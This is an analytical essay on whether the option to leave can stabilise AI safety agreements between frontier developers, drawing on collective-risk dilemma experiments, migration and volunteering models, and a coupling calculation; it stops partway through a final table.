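# Can the option to leave stabilise AI safety agreements between developers when shared risk rises?

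## The collective-risk dilemma and what it means for an AI developer to leave an agreement

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, can agree to follow common safety rules, which form a safety regime whether or not anyone enforces them. Each developer loses time and revenue by following the rules but benefits from a lower chance of a catastrophe that would harm them all. If the regime looks likely to fail because some members are doing too little, a developer that has kept to the rules may consider leaving. The freedom to leave may lead the other members to work harder to preserve the regime, or to give up on it sooner. The effect depends largely on what the leaver gets and how its departure changes the risk to everyone else.

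This case resembles real ones. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that in September 2026 the four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development and put safety ahead of growth, even at a cost. Later that month, six US companies signed the White House Accord, a set of voluntary safety commitments, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.

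Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has a model that fits this situation fairly well. In a collective-risk dilemma, if a group's total contributions miss a target, all members lose what they have left, with some probability. *Risk-driven migration and the collective-risk social dilemma* (Chen, Szolnoki and Perc, 2012) simulates a version in which players move away from groups that are likely to fail, and finds that this helps cooperation to spread. The result is not a good argument for a generous right to leave an AI safety agreement, because a player who moves in the simulation joins a new group with its own level of risk. An AI developer that leaves is still exposed to a global catastrophe, and its leaving may make one more likely.

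### The experiment of 2008

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced the collective-risk dilemma in 2008, with climate change in mind. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, a later experiment on the same design, restates the rules. Each of six people received €40. In each of ten rounds, everyone put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had not paid in, and the experimenters spent the fund on a newspaper advertisement about climate change. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. Nobody got contributions back in either case.

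An equal share of the target is €20 per person, half of the starting money. A group that pays it ends with a certain €20 each. If nobody pays anything, members can expect to keep more or less than that, depending on the risk:

| Risk of losing everything if the target is missed | Kept by each member if all pay €20 | Expected amount kept if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
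| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, the groups that failed acted reasonably, because paying €20 to remove a one-in-ten chance of losing €40 is a bad trade. At 50%, both outcomes are worth the same on average, so someone who cares only about expected money has no reason to prefer either. The 90% result is more disturbing, because the members of half the groups each gave up a certain €20 for an expected €4 or less. Ten groups per treatment is a small sample, though, and the success rate varies between experiments. Waichman, Requate and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Conventional Wisdom*, cite a study by Tavoni and colleagues in which half of the groups with equal endowments reached the €120 target at a 50% risk, compared with one in ten in the experiment by Milinski's team.

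### When a contribution is worth making

Each player starts with an endowment b. A player that cooperates, called a contributor, contributes c, while a free rider contributes nothing. If the group misses the target, disaster strikes with failure probability p. A contributor is pivotal if the group would miss the target without it.

A pivotal member that pays keeps b − c, because the group then meets the target. If it refuses, the group misses the target, and the member keeps b with probability 1 − p, which is worth b(1 − p) on average. Paying is at least as good when

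b − c ≥ b(1 − p), which simplifies to p ≥ c/b.

In the 2008 experiment c/b was 20/40, so the dividing line lay at 50%, exactly where the middle treatment was.

This version assumes that the disaster takes everything and that the player cares only about its average payoff. Waichman and colleagues' general condition is that the player likes the certain b − c at least as much as the gamble it faces when nobody pays. If the disaster destroys only a share q of what is left, the condition for a player who cares only about its average payoff becomes pq ≥ c/b. Their experiment used a risk of about two-thirds and a loss of three-quarters, so pq was again about one half. A player that dislikes gambling will pay at a somewhat lower p, because paying removes the risk.

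A member that is not pivotal has no such reason to contribute. If the group will reach the target without its contribution, it keeps b by free-riding but only b − c by contributing. If the group will miss the target either way, contributing only reduces what it might keep. A member usually does not know whether it is pivotal. Liu, Chen and Szolnoki show in *Coevolutionary dynamics via adaptive feedback in collective-risk social dilemma game* that contributing has a higher expected payoff than free-riding only if the chance of being pivotal, multiplied by p and b, exceeds c.

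With six players, three contributors needed and c equal to a tenth of b, as in examples from Liu and colleagues, contributing is worthwhile for a member that is certain to be pivotal once p reaches 0.1. If the member thinks each of the other five will contribute with probability 0.5, it has a 31% chance of being pivotal, because exactly two of them must contribute, and p has to reach 0.32. If it thinks each will contribute with probability 0.9, its chance of being pivotal falls below 1% and no value of p is high enough, so confidence in the others can undermine cooperation just as distrust can.

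The game therefore has at least two different stable outcomes when p is above c/b, where "stable" means that no single player gains by changing its own choice. If nobody else contributes, a player's €40 cannot fill the €120 fund, so the player keeps it. If everybody contributes and the payments add up to exactly the target, every member's payment is needed, so nobody gains by stopping. Waichman and colleagues point out that there can be a range of outcomes that prevent the disaster, which differ in who pays how much. At a risk of 90%, for instance, four members could pay €30 each while two pay nothing. The payers keep €10, more than the €4 they could expect if they refused.

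This no longer holds when members pay in more than is needed. If all six pay €24, the fund holds €144, and any one of them can stop paying without consequence. An engineer would want a margin for error in a safety regime, but that margin also makes each member dispensable. The number of members matters for a similar reason. Fontanari (2024), in *Cooperation in the face of crisis*, finds that a higher risk of loss promotes cooperation and that larger groups tend to undermine it. The small number of frontier developers favours an AI regime, since each of them is more likely to be pivotal than one country among two hundred.

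### From the game to AI developers

The players are the developers, and the closest model of their game is in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026). Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a full pause to maximum speed. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a fixed rate. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time, tends to become more likely as the gap grows, and permanently ends both firms' profits. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means holding capabilities to what safety work can support. The firms have no agreement to leave, but the model includes the other parts of the dilemma.

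A contribution is whatever a developer gives up for common safety, such as faster capability gains, an earlier release, or staff who could have worked on products. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the progress a developer loses to safety testing an "alignment tax". Anthropic made two such contributions in November 2026. It delayed its next system's pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, until at least January, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. It also held back the general release of new advanced models so that safeguards could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

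One company can meet only part of what the target requires. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, distinguishes steps a company can take alone from those that need others. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, but common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress need the other companies too, and some forms of coordination need government support for legal reasons. Unlike in the 2008 game, c also depends on what rivals do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's, so a firm that slows down recovers part of the loss if its rival slows down as well.

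The target is the hardest part of the experiment to apply to AI. In the experiment it was €120, and everyone knew it. For AI it is something like never letting capabilities outrun the means of controlling them, and nobody knows at what point that would happen. In the experiments reported in Barrett and Dannenberg's *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), knowing where a dangerous threshold lay made collective action almost certain, because people feared crossing it, even when they were unsure how bad the damage would be. Cooperation collapsed when the threshold itself was uncertain, which turned the game into a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by not contributing, whatever the others do.

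Some accounts of AI competition start from a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that racing towards artificial general intelligence is each side's best choice whatever the other does, arguing that racing raises several risks and makes opponents more likely to race. In the game's terms, the two camps disagree about how large p is and how far one developer's restraint can lower it. Both positions are compatible with Fudenberg and Koh's results, in which racing is the only equilibrium at low risk, either racing or pacing can sustain itself at intermediate risk, much like the two stable outcomes of the 2008 game, and pacing is the only equilibrium at high risk. Even a developer that accepts all this may hope that others will hold back instead. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes underinvestment in AI safety to that free-rider incentive, which operates even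 when every party recognises the benefit.

The probability p also behaves differently in AI. In Milinski's experiment, a group that missed the target by €2 ran the same risk as one that had paid nothing. In a second paper, *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas* (2012), Chen, Szolnoki and Perc let the risk grow with the shortfall, which seems the better fit for AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because the choices of developers and governments change the odds. If he is right, contributions that fall short of the target still reduce the risk somewhat, so a developer can have a reason to contribute even when its own share doesn't decide whether the target is met.

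In the experiment, everyone at risk was a player. An AI catastrophe would also harm people who have no part in the regime. A company that counts only its own future profits therefore has much less to lose than the world does, which means a much smaller b. This raises c/b, so the company stops contributing at levels of risk that the public would find intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh model firms that count only their own profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of the wider losses into account.

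### What "leaving" can mean

"Leaving" can refer to three very different acts, one of which is relocation. In the migration model of Chen and colleagues, a player is more likely to move to an empty neighbouring site when its current groups are more likely to fail. Its prospects then depend on how much its new neighbours contribute. Relocation requires another group whose risk is separate from that of the group left behind, and for a global AI catastrophe there may be no such group. A developer that moves its offices to another country gets new regulators but remains exposed to the models that its former partners build.

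A developer can also stop developing AI. Amodei considers a general halt infeasible and undesirable, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely. A company that stops gives up much of its business and adds no further capabilities, but is still exposed to the risk from what others build. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, capabilities already above the safety threshold also keep generating risk during a pause, until safety work catches up.

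A developer that has lost faith in a regime has nowhere to relocate to and a strong commercial reason not to stop, so it will most likely drop the rules and keep developing. This is the usual case in AI, and "exit" without qualification refers to it. A developer exits openly, whereas an ordinary free rider stays in the regime on paper and quietly stops contributing. The other members may take months to notice a free rider, but they learn of an exit at once and can respond. Otherwise the two acts are much alike. In both, the developer saves c and still stands to lose b if the disaster comes, and if its contribution was pivotal, the group misses the target without it.

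## How moving away from failing groups raises cooperation

In the simulation by Chen and colleagues, contributing spreads further when players leave failing groups than when they move at random. This happens because of where players end up and whom they then copy, not because anyone threatens to leave or contributes to keep others from leaving. Whether anything similar could happen among developers therefore depends on the details of the procedure.

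### One step of the simulation

The players live on a square grid whose edges wrap around. Each site holds at most one player, and the density, the share of occupied sites, stays fixed. Contributors and free riders start in roughly equal numbers at random sites. Each player has an endowment b of 1. The computer repeatedly picks a random player, who plays, may move, and may then copy a neighbour.

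The chosen player forms a group with whichever of its eight neighbouring sites have someone on them. It also belongs to the groups centred on those neighbours, so a player with eight neighbours takes part in nine games. The target for a group of n members is T = αn, where α is the share of members that must contribute. Chen and colleagues compare this target with the number of contributors and ignore the sum paid, so c affects what a contributor keeps but has no bearing on whether its group succeeds. A group with enough contributors is safe. For any other group, the failure probability is

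p = ((T − number of contributors) / T)^β.

The exponent β sets how the probability of loss, p, depends on the shortfall. When β = 1, p is proportional to the shortfall, and when β = 0, any shortfall makes loss certain.

Take a full group of nine with α = 0.7. The target is 6.3, so seven members have to contribute. If only four do, the group is 2.3 short, and p is 2.3/6.3, or about 0.37, at β = 1. It rises to 0.60 at β = 0.5 and to 1 at β = 0. The same formula gives the other rows:

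| Contributors among nine members | p at β = 1 | p at β = 0.5 | p at β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 1 |
| 7 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The player then averages p over all its groups and moves with that probability, so an average of 0.37 means that it moves 37% of the time. It moves to an empty site picked at random from the eight around it. Leaving becomes steadily more likely as the risk rises, with no threshold above which players always leave and below which they always stay. Once all of a player's groups have met the target, p is zero and the player stays where it is.

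The player has no idea whether the new site is any better. If all eight sites around it are full, it stays, whatever the risk. (A player with no neighbours has to move, a technical rule that makes little difference to the results.)

Finally, the player looks at one random neighbour and may copy its behaviour. The chance of copying is 50% if the two have done equally well across all their games, 88% if the neighbour is ahead by one endowment, and 12% if it is behind by the same amount. The results were qualitatively the same when Chen and colleagues had players copy their best-performing neighbour instead.

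### Why contributors gain ground

Within any group, free riders do at least as well as contributors, because both face the same risk and free riders contribute nothing. Copying within a group can therefore only spread free-riding or, at best, when p is 1 and everyone ends with nothing, let chance decide which behaviour spreads.

Contributors can do better than free riders only when the two are in groups with different outcomes. A contributor in a successful group does better on average than a free rider in a failing one if p > c/b. This is the same threshold as for a pivotal member in the 2008 experiment, but that member was choosing between two options of its own, whereas here one player copies another who is in a different place and has a different payoff.

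Movement creates more of these useful borders, even though free riders and contributors follow the same rule. A group with no contributors has p = 1 at every β (top row of the table), so free riders surrounded only by other free riders move at every opportunity. In the simulations, their clusters always break up. Contributors whose groups meet the target have p = 0 and stay where they are.

Scattering alone isn't enough, and with a low target it backfires. Chen and colleagues ran one simulation with α = 0.2, β = 0.2 and c/b = 0.5, starting from one island of contributors, one of free riders and one mixed. At that target, one contributor is enough for a group of up to five. The island of free riders broke up, and some of them moved to the island of contributors, where their new groups still succeeded. The newcomers kept their whole endowment, so their neighbours copied them, and free-riding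 took over the island. Eventually only free riders remained, and they kept moving indefinitely because all their groups were failing.

With α = 0.9 and everything else unchanged, contributors took over completely. At these settings, a group in which half the members contribute has p of about 0.85, so at first both types on the mixed island earned almost nothing and copied each other more or less at random. Eventually, chance put enough contributors side by side for a group to reach its target. This tended to happen first at the island's edge, where there were fewer free riders. Those contributors then earned more, and contributing spread from there.

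More surprisingly, Chen and colleagues found that the contributors that spread were thinly scattered, and that scattered contributors withstood free riders better than compact clusters did. Older studies attribute spatial cooperation to such clusters, in which contributors mostly meet one another. The target formula explains why scattered contributors did better.

Suppose that α = 0.8 and c/b = 0.5, and that one free rider joins a solid block of contributors. The groups around it have eight contributors out of nine and need 7.2, so they still succeed. The free rider keeps its full endowment while its neighbours keep half of theirs, and they start to copy it. Now suppose that it joins three contributors with empty sites around them. The group of four needs 3.2 contributors and has three. At β = 0.1, p jumps from zero to 0.76, and the free rider can expect to keep 0.24, less than half of what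 a contributor keeps in a group that is still intact. Nobody has much reason to copy it, and it will probably move on. When it does, the target for the three that remain falls to 2.4 and their group succeeds again. (A target that stays put when a member leaves would not rescue them in this way.)

At these settings, a group of fewer than five fails if it has even one free rider, while a group of five to nine can succeed with one. Almost every member of a small group is therefore pivotal. In the simulation with α = 0.8 and β = 0.1, free riders broke into the compact block, but the mixture they left behind was failing, and the scattered contributors then took it over.

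This protection disappears when the same small shortfall from the group's target carries less risk. At β = 0.6, a free rider that joins three contributors faces a p of only 0.19 and expects to keep 0.81, well above the 0.5 expected by a contributor in an intact group. In the matching simulation, free-riding took over everywhere.

### The target, the risk curve and the cost

Chen and colleagues varied all three systematically. A higher cost always hurts, a higher target helps, and a more forgiving risk curve hurts. At a density of 0.3, the combinations in which contributors survive shrink quickly as c/b rises:

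| c/b | When contributors survive |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | At almost any target above zero, with full cooperation possible even at a low α or a high β |
| 0.3 | Not at low α; full cooperation still possible at high α |
| 0.5 | Only at high α combined with low β |
| Well above 0.5 | Never |

In most simulations, one type takes over the whole grid. Lasting coexistence occurs only in narrow parameter ranges, for example at α = 0.4, β = 0.9 and c/b = 0.3. There, free riders do well and spread while they are rare, then fail and lose ground again once they become crowded.

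A more demanding target can produce more cooperation because groups can easily meet a low target even with free riders, who then share in the success and give others a profitable example to copy. A low target also keeps risk down, so players are content to stay and contributors remain next to the free riders who exploit them. *Climate change induced migration and the evolution of cooperation*, a simulation by Dhakal, Chiong and colleagues (2020), supports this with a different set-up. Its players belong to non-overlapping groups, each of which needs a minimum share of cooperators before it gains anything. Members decide whether to migrate based on the climate risk in their present group and their ability to adapt. Migration raised cooperation in this simulation too, and a higher minimum share raised it further.

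When every site is full and nobody can move, a risk that rises steeply with any shortfall in contributions can reduce cooperation. Chen and colleagues found this in their companion paper on averting group failures, in groups of five where four or five members had to contribute. At a target of 4.5 and c/b = 0.2, a very steep curve led to universal free-riding, whereas a curve of medium steepness led to universal contribution. This happened because contributors at the edge of a cluster always had a free rider in some of their groups, and under the steep curve those groups faced as high a risk as if nobody had contributed. With empty sites, a contributor can have a group of two or three with no free rider in it, which is probably why the migration model doesn't have this problem.

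The shape of the risk curve matters beyond these two models. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, analysed any curve in which risk falls as contributions rise, and found that its shape can determine whether cooperation is feasible. Nobody knows the curve for AI. If a safety regime that almost meets its target is almost safe, then β is high in this model and members can free-ride at little risk to themselves, which would make cooperation harder to sustain.

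### Moving because of risk, and moving at random

To test whether any movement would have done as well, Chen and colleagues gave every player the same fixed chance of moving and left the payoffs unchanged. At a density of 0.3 and c/b of 0.3, movement driven by risk led to more cooperation than fixed-rate movement at every target and every β they tried. A high fixed rate was especially bad for cooperation and severely suppressed it in some ranges. Both versions had the same number of empty sites, so the difference must come from the rule that decides who moves.

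When players leave at a fixed rate, contributors abandon successful groups as often as failing ones. Helbing and Yu (2009), in *The outbreak of cooperation among success-driven individuals under noisy conditions*, note that random movement can help free riders to invade and that it breaks up the neighbourhoods in which contributors benefit from each other. Their players have more information than those of Chen and colleagues. They work out the payoff at each empty site within a certain range and move to the best. The game is a prisoner's dilemma played with four neighbours. At every step, 5% of players, chosen at random, relocated and had their behaviour reset, in 95% of cases to defection. Cooperation still emerged in a population that had started with none. It took a very long time for a large enough cluster of cooperators to form by chance, but cooperation then spread fast.

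Players who know nothing about their destination can do well because getting away from free riders matters more than finding contributors. Xiao, Chen and Szolnoki (2020), in *Leaving bads provides better outcome than approaching goods in a social dilemma*, put 1,000 players on a continuous plane and varied how strongly each was repelled by nearby free riders or drawn to nearby contributors. Cooperation rose steadily with the weight on repulsion. In their sample runs, contributors won when players only fled free riders. Contributors died out when players only approached contributors, when the two motives had equal weight, and when movement was random. Free riders also want to be near contributors, so approaching contributors brings free riders along too. Even fleeing free riders worked less well as players moved faster.

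Biologists call the simplest form of this rule "Walk Away". *Principles of cooperation across systems* traces it to foraging, where an animal does well to "stay if things are good, otherwise leave", and describes how applying the same rule to social groups can give cooperation a higher payoff than defection.

Later work suggests that migration can undermine cooperation even when it depends on how the group is doing, whereas Chen and colleagues conclude that only random migration can. Kroumi (2025), in *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games*, mathematically solved a model in which contributors migrate in response to free riders and can still harm themselves. The population consists of many separate groups. Free riders' offspring move at a constant background rate, while contributors' offspring have an extra chance of moving, proportional to the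 share of free riders in their group raised to a power γ. In a group that is half free riders, this extra chance is half its maximum at γ = 1 but only an eighth at γ = 3, where it stays small until free riders are a large majority of the group.

When background movement is rare, this response changes a single contributor's chance of eventually taking over the population by an amount proportional to

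(2 − γ) / (6γ(γ + 1)).

In Kroumi's model, contributors that respond to their surroundings by moving raise the odds of cooperation when γ is below 2 and lower them when it is above 2, compared with contributors that don't respond. Contributors that leave early find each other and form cooperative groups, while those that leave late have already been exploited for too long. The effect disappears when everyone moves a great deal anyway, because the population then behaves as one well-mixed group. Only contributors respond to their surroundings in this model, whereas in the simulation by Chen and colleagues much of the benefit comes from free riders moving. Kroumi's model is the closer match to a safety agreement if the members most likely to leave are the ones that were complying with it.

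Two further simulations find harm from purposeful movement, and in both of them it depends on how crowded the population is.

### What happens as the grid fills up

In the migration model, cooperation rises steeply with density and then falls. When there are very few players, contributors can't form groups large enough to survive. At somewhat higher densities, still well below a full grid, contributors can take over completely even under poor conditions, such as a target of α = 0.1 or a forgiving β of 0.8. Under those same conditions, they die out as the density approaches one.

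Part of the reason is that players have nowhere to go. If players occupy sites at random, the chance that all eight sites around a given player are full is the density to the power of eight. At a density of 0.5 that is 0.4%, so a player that wants to leave almost always can. At 0.8 it is 17%, at 0.9 it is 43%, and at 0.95 it is 66%. On a full grid it is 100%, so nobody can move, even when a group is certain to fail and every member would try to leave with probability one.

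But empty sites can raise cooperation even when players cannot move. In *Percolation threshold determines the optimal population density for public cooperation*, Wang, Szolnoki and Perc (2012) removed players at random from a grid on which movement was impossible. The rest played an ordinary public goods game, in which contributions are multiplied and shared equally, with no target to reach. Cooperation peaked at a density of about 0.62, just above the 0.59 at which occupied sites first form a connected cluster spanning the grid. Around this density, there are enough links for contributing to spread between neighbours, while the gaps keep free riders from exploiting large groups. So the density results of Chen and colleagues combine the benefit of having room to leave with that of smaller, partly separated groups. Their comparison with random movement is better evidence that leaving itself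 helps.

Near that density, the freedom to leave can even reduce cooperation. In *When costly migration helps to improve cooperation* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2022), players could stay put or pay a small fee to be able to move. Those that paid left whenever fewer than half of their neighbours contributed. At a density of 0.25 this clearly raised cooperation, because movers spread contributing to groups that would otherwise have been cut off. At 0.65, when contributions were multiplied by only a modest factor, cooperation was lower than if nobody had been able to move, because the movers bunched together and broke the links along which contributing had been spreading. In crowded populations, contributors that had paid the fee still could not get away from free riders. Only free riders benefited from paying it there, and only in a narrow range of conditions.

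Bara, Santos and Turrini (2024), in *The impact of mobility costs on cooperation and welfare in spatial social dilemmas*, found a different pattern in a game where free riders pollute their surroundings and contributors clean them. Players move towards cleaner sites but lose more payoff the farther they move. With 20 players on a grid of 2,500 sites, a low penalty for moving mostly helped the free riders. Contributors stayed on the sites they had cleaned, while free riders kept moving and found them before they could group together. With 50 or 80 players on the same grid, contributors formed clusters fast enough and could take over even when they started as less than 30% of the players. All these densities are very low compared with those in the other models, so one level of crowding is unlikely to be best in every model. *Opportunistic Migration in Spatial Evolutionary Games*, a 2013 simulation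 study of the rule used by Helbing and Yu, likewise found that the rule raises cooperation only for some combinations of how far players can see and how far they interact.

The full grid is the closest match to frontier AI, because developers have no separate risk to move to. Exit then means switching from contributing to free riding while staying on the same site, which is the change that movement helps to contain.

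### What else the result needs

In these models, players don't strictly need empty sites to move to. In Kroumi's model every place is taken, and a newcomer replaces a resident of another group. But the destination must still have its own risk, separate from the old group's. Bara and colleagues relax this condition a little. Pollution in their model travels but weakens with distance, so a player can still escape it by moving far enough. A separate question, and an important one for AI, is how much of the benefit remains when a player that leaves still faces part of the old group's risk.

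The number of players also matters. The main simulations used a grid of 50 by 50 sites, which at a density of 0.3 means 750 players in hundreds of overlapping groups. Contributors could lose out almost everywhere and cooperation could still recover, provided that a few of them landed together somewhere by chance. The six companies that signed the White House Accord would all fit into one group of nine, so if that group failed, there would be no other group from which cooperation could spread back. Having few developers may make each one more likely to be pivotal, but it makes this mechanism less likely to sustain an AI regime.

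Moving only rearranges the players, while imitation turns free riders into contributors. Helbing and Yu tested each process alone under noisy conditions, and neither promoted cooperation. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) studies movement among software agents that cannot change type. In it, 448 agents that always produce a shared resource and 192 that only consume it learn by trial and error where to go on a ring of 64 locations. When only the producers learned, they gathered tightly around the richest spots. The total benefit from the resource rose by about 2%, but losses from crowding more than doubled, and overall welfare ended 20% lower than with random movement. Their game has no target to meet, so clustering is less useful there than in a collective-risk dilemma. Still, the result shows that agents who each learn to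 go where their own reward is higher can together make themselves worse off.

The exact rule for copying seems less important than whether real actors copy success in this way at all. Chen and colleagues tried one alternative rule, and *Network topology and movement cost, not updating mechanism* (Pires, Erovenko and Broom, 2023) compared several in models where players move around a network and found that the choice seldom changed the outcome. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, people did not seem to cooperate more when they could move. In the simulation, free riders lose their appeal because their groups fail repeatedly and the losses show up in the payoffs that their neighbours compare. AI developers also watch one another, but the results they can see are revenue, market share and model releases, so a developer that ignores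 safety rules may look like the most successful company in the industry until something goes badly wrong.

This process requires every player to survive failure. A player that loses its endowment is less likely to be copied for a while, but at the next step it gets a new endowment and another chance to move. In the run with α = 0.9, groups in which half the players contributed were failing about 85% of the time when contributing first took hold. In the published sequence, contributors took over the whole population after 465 rounds, with each player getting an average of one turn per round. A catastrophe that permanently ended the developers' business would stop the process in the first round.

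## What a developer gains by leaving, and whether it escapes the risk

In the classic model of leaving, a player who leaves is safe. *Volunteering as Red Queen Mechanism for Co-operation in Public Goods Games* (Hauert, De Monte and colleagues, 2002) lets players stay out of a common project and live on a small fixed income that nobody else can affect. Unlike players in the migration model, they don't need an empty site to move to. This option keeps free riders from taking over for good, even when players are anonymous and remember nothing. An AI developer can also stay out of a common project, but a global catastrophe would still reach it. We can calculate how much this changes the value of leaving with a few lines of algebra.

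### A safe income outside the game

Hauert and colleagues assume a large population. From time to time, a random sample of players is invited to a public goods game, which has no target and no disaster. Those who decline, called loners, each receive the safe income σ. Among the S players who accept, each contributor pays 1 into a pool, the pool grows by a factor r, and all S share it equally. A free rider therefore gets r/S for every contributor in the group, and a contributor gets the same minus 1. The safe income is more than the 0 that each player gets in a group of only free riders, and less than the r − 1 that each gets in a group of only contributors.

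Each behaviour does well until it becomes common. When most players contribute, free riders earn more and others copy them. When most players free ride, the pool is nearly empty and loners earn more. When most players are loners, only small groups form, and contributors in a small group can get back more than they put in. In a group of S players, a contributor gets back r/S for each unit contributed, so contributing is worthwhile once the group is smaller than r. EvoLudo's *Volunteering in Public Goods games* places the comeback of contributors at the same point. At r = 3, a contributor gets back 1.50 per unit in a group of two but only 0.60 in a group of five.

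As in the migration model, contributors can earn more on average than free riders, even though they earn less than the free riders in their own group. Hauert and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of ten at r = 5. In the group with eight contributors, contributors earn $3 and free riders $4. In the group with two, contributors earn nothing and free riders $1. Across both groups, contributors average $2.40 and free riders $1.60.

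The smallest group has two members, so the cycle lasts only if r exceeds 2. At lower r, nearly everyone stays out most of the time, with short bursts of contributing. At higher r, the three behaviours rotate indefinitely, and each earns exactly σ on average over a full cycle. Players are no better off than if the game did not exist, which is why the title refers to Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who has to run to stay in the same place. When Hauert and colleagues put the players on a grid with σ = 1, contributors survived whenever r was above 2, whereas r had to be above about 3.9 when everyone had to take part. But at low r the average payoff fell below σ, so the players would have been better off with no common project.

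In *Volunteering leads to rock-paper-scissors dynamics in a public goods game*, Semmann, Krambeck and Milinski (2003) tested the cycle on 280 biology students in 20 groups of 14. In each of 57 rounds, a computer picked six students from a group. Each could take a safe €1.25 or join the pool, and those who joined decided whether to pay in €1.25 without knowing how many others had joined. The experimenters multiplied the pool by 3.6 and split it equally among those who had joined. Each euro paid in returned 60 cents to the contributor if all six students joined, and €1.20 if three did.

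In the first seven rounds, the students saw invented decisions in which one behaviour was the most common. In round eight they mostly reacted as the theory predicts, staying out if they had seen mostly free-riding, contributing if they had seen mostly staying out, and free-riding if they had seen mostly contributing. They then saw one another's real decisions for 50 rounds, and the most common behaviour changed in the predicted direction significantly more often than in the opposite direction. Over the last 30 rounds, about 32% stayed out, 30% contributed and 38% free-rode. Over the whole game, contributors earned €1.32 per round and free riders €1.46, both only a little more than the €1.25 they could have earned by staying out.

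That level of contribution is higher than experimenters usually see late in a public goods game, although Semmann and colleagues ran no comparison groups in which everyone had to take part. It would still be a poor result for a safety regime that needs most developers to comply. If only three in ten comply at any time, the regime would miss its target almost all the time, and one catastrophe while compliance is low would be enough to defeat its purpose.

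The option to leave doesn't guarantee protection against permanent collapse either. In *Interplay of Reward and Size of Groups*, Stock, Valverde and colleagues (2024) simulated finite populations whose members sometimes copied a behaviour that was doing worse than their own. In populations of up to 4,096 with groups of eight, the cycles eventually stopped because one behaviour took over. At r of about 3, contributing, free-riding and staying out were almost equally likely to take over. When copying was less random, all three could coexist. Players in this simulation only copy, so a behaviour that dies out can't return. Developers are somewhat better off because they can go back to a policy that everyone has dropped, but there are only a handful of them, and smaller populations stopped cycling sooner.

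Small groups are a problem in other models too. In the simulations of *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection*, where some contributors also fine free riders at their own expense, the freedom to stay out reduced cooperation in small groups, whatever the payoff for staying out. In large groups it helped, but only within a limited range of those payoffs. *Optional participation only provides a narrow scope for sustaining cooperation* (2024) argues that optional participation in general helps only under narrow conditions. Control over who joins may matter more. Nakamaru and Yokoyama (2014), in *The Effect of Ostracism and Optional Participation on the Evolution of Cooperation*, found that cooperation could last when all existing members had to approve a newcomer, but not when anyone who wanted to join could.

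In all these models, the loner's income doesn't depend on what happens to the group. The nearest equivalent in AI would be a company that gives up AI development, returns to another business and is unharmed if its former partners lose control of their systems. Semmann and colleagues recognised the limit of this option in their own example, the climate, which nobody can stop sharing.

### Letting the disaster reach those who left

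The collective-risk dilemma needs only one change to cover this. Suppose that a player who leaves still faces a share k of the pool's failure probability p. This share is the coupling. At k = 0 the leaver escapes completely, and at k = 1 it escapes nothing. Leaving also costs m, which the player bears whether or not the disaster comes. If the pool misses its target, a leaver can expect

b(1 − kp) − m.

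Hauert's loner is the special case k = 0, with a safe income of b − m. *Learning Collective Action under Risk Diversity* (2022) comes close to the general case, although nobody leaves in it. In its model, a missed target harms each member with a different probability. A member prefers everyone contributing to nobody contributing only if its own probability is high enough. If contributing takes a fifth of its endowment and the harm would take nine-tenths, the minimum is about 10% for a member as risk-averse as the model assumes. A member with a lower probability has no stake in the group's success, and neither would a leaver with a small enough k.

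An example with b = 100, c = 20 and m = 5 shows the effect of coupling. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured any of them for an AI developer. The example also holds p fixed when a player leaves, although *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (Song, Shen and colleagues, 2025) shows that leavers can help or harm those who stay.

A free rider in a failing pool expects b(1 − p) if it stays. Leaving is better only if

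p > m / (b(1 − k)).

With full escape, the free rider leaves once p exceeds 0.05. This threshold rises to 0.25 at k = 0.8 and to 1 at k = 0.95. At k = 0.95, the free rider stays even when disaster is certain, because leaving means giving up 5 for only a 5% chance of keeping 100.

A contributor has more to gain from leaving, since it also stops paying c. If the pool will fail whatever it does, it expects (b − c)(1 − p) by staying, and its gain from leaving is

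c − m + p(b − c − kb).

A contributor's gain from leaving is the sum of c(1 − p), the expected value of no longer contributing, and bp(1 − k) − m, the value of getting away from the pool. The contributor could also gain c(1 − p) by staying in the pool and free-riding.

A pivotal contributor keeps b − c if it stays, so staying is at least as good for it as leaving when kp is at least (c − m)/b, which is 0.15 with these numbers.

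| Coupling k | A free rider leaves a failing pool if p exceeds | A contributor's gain from leaving a pool that will fail anyway | A pivotal contributor prefers staying to leaving if p is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
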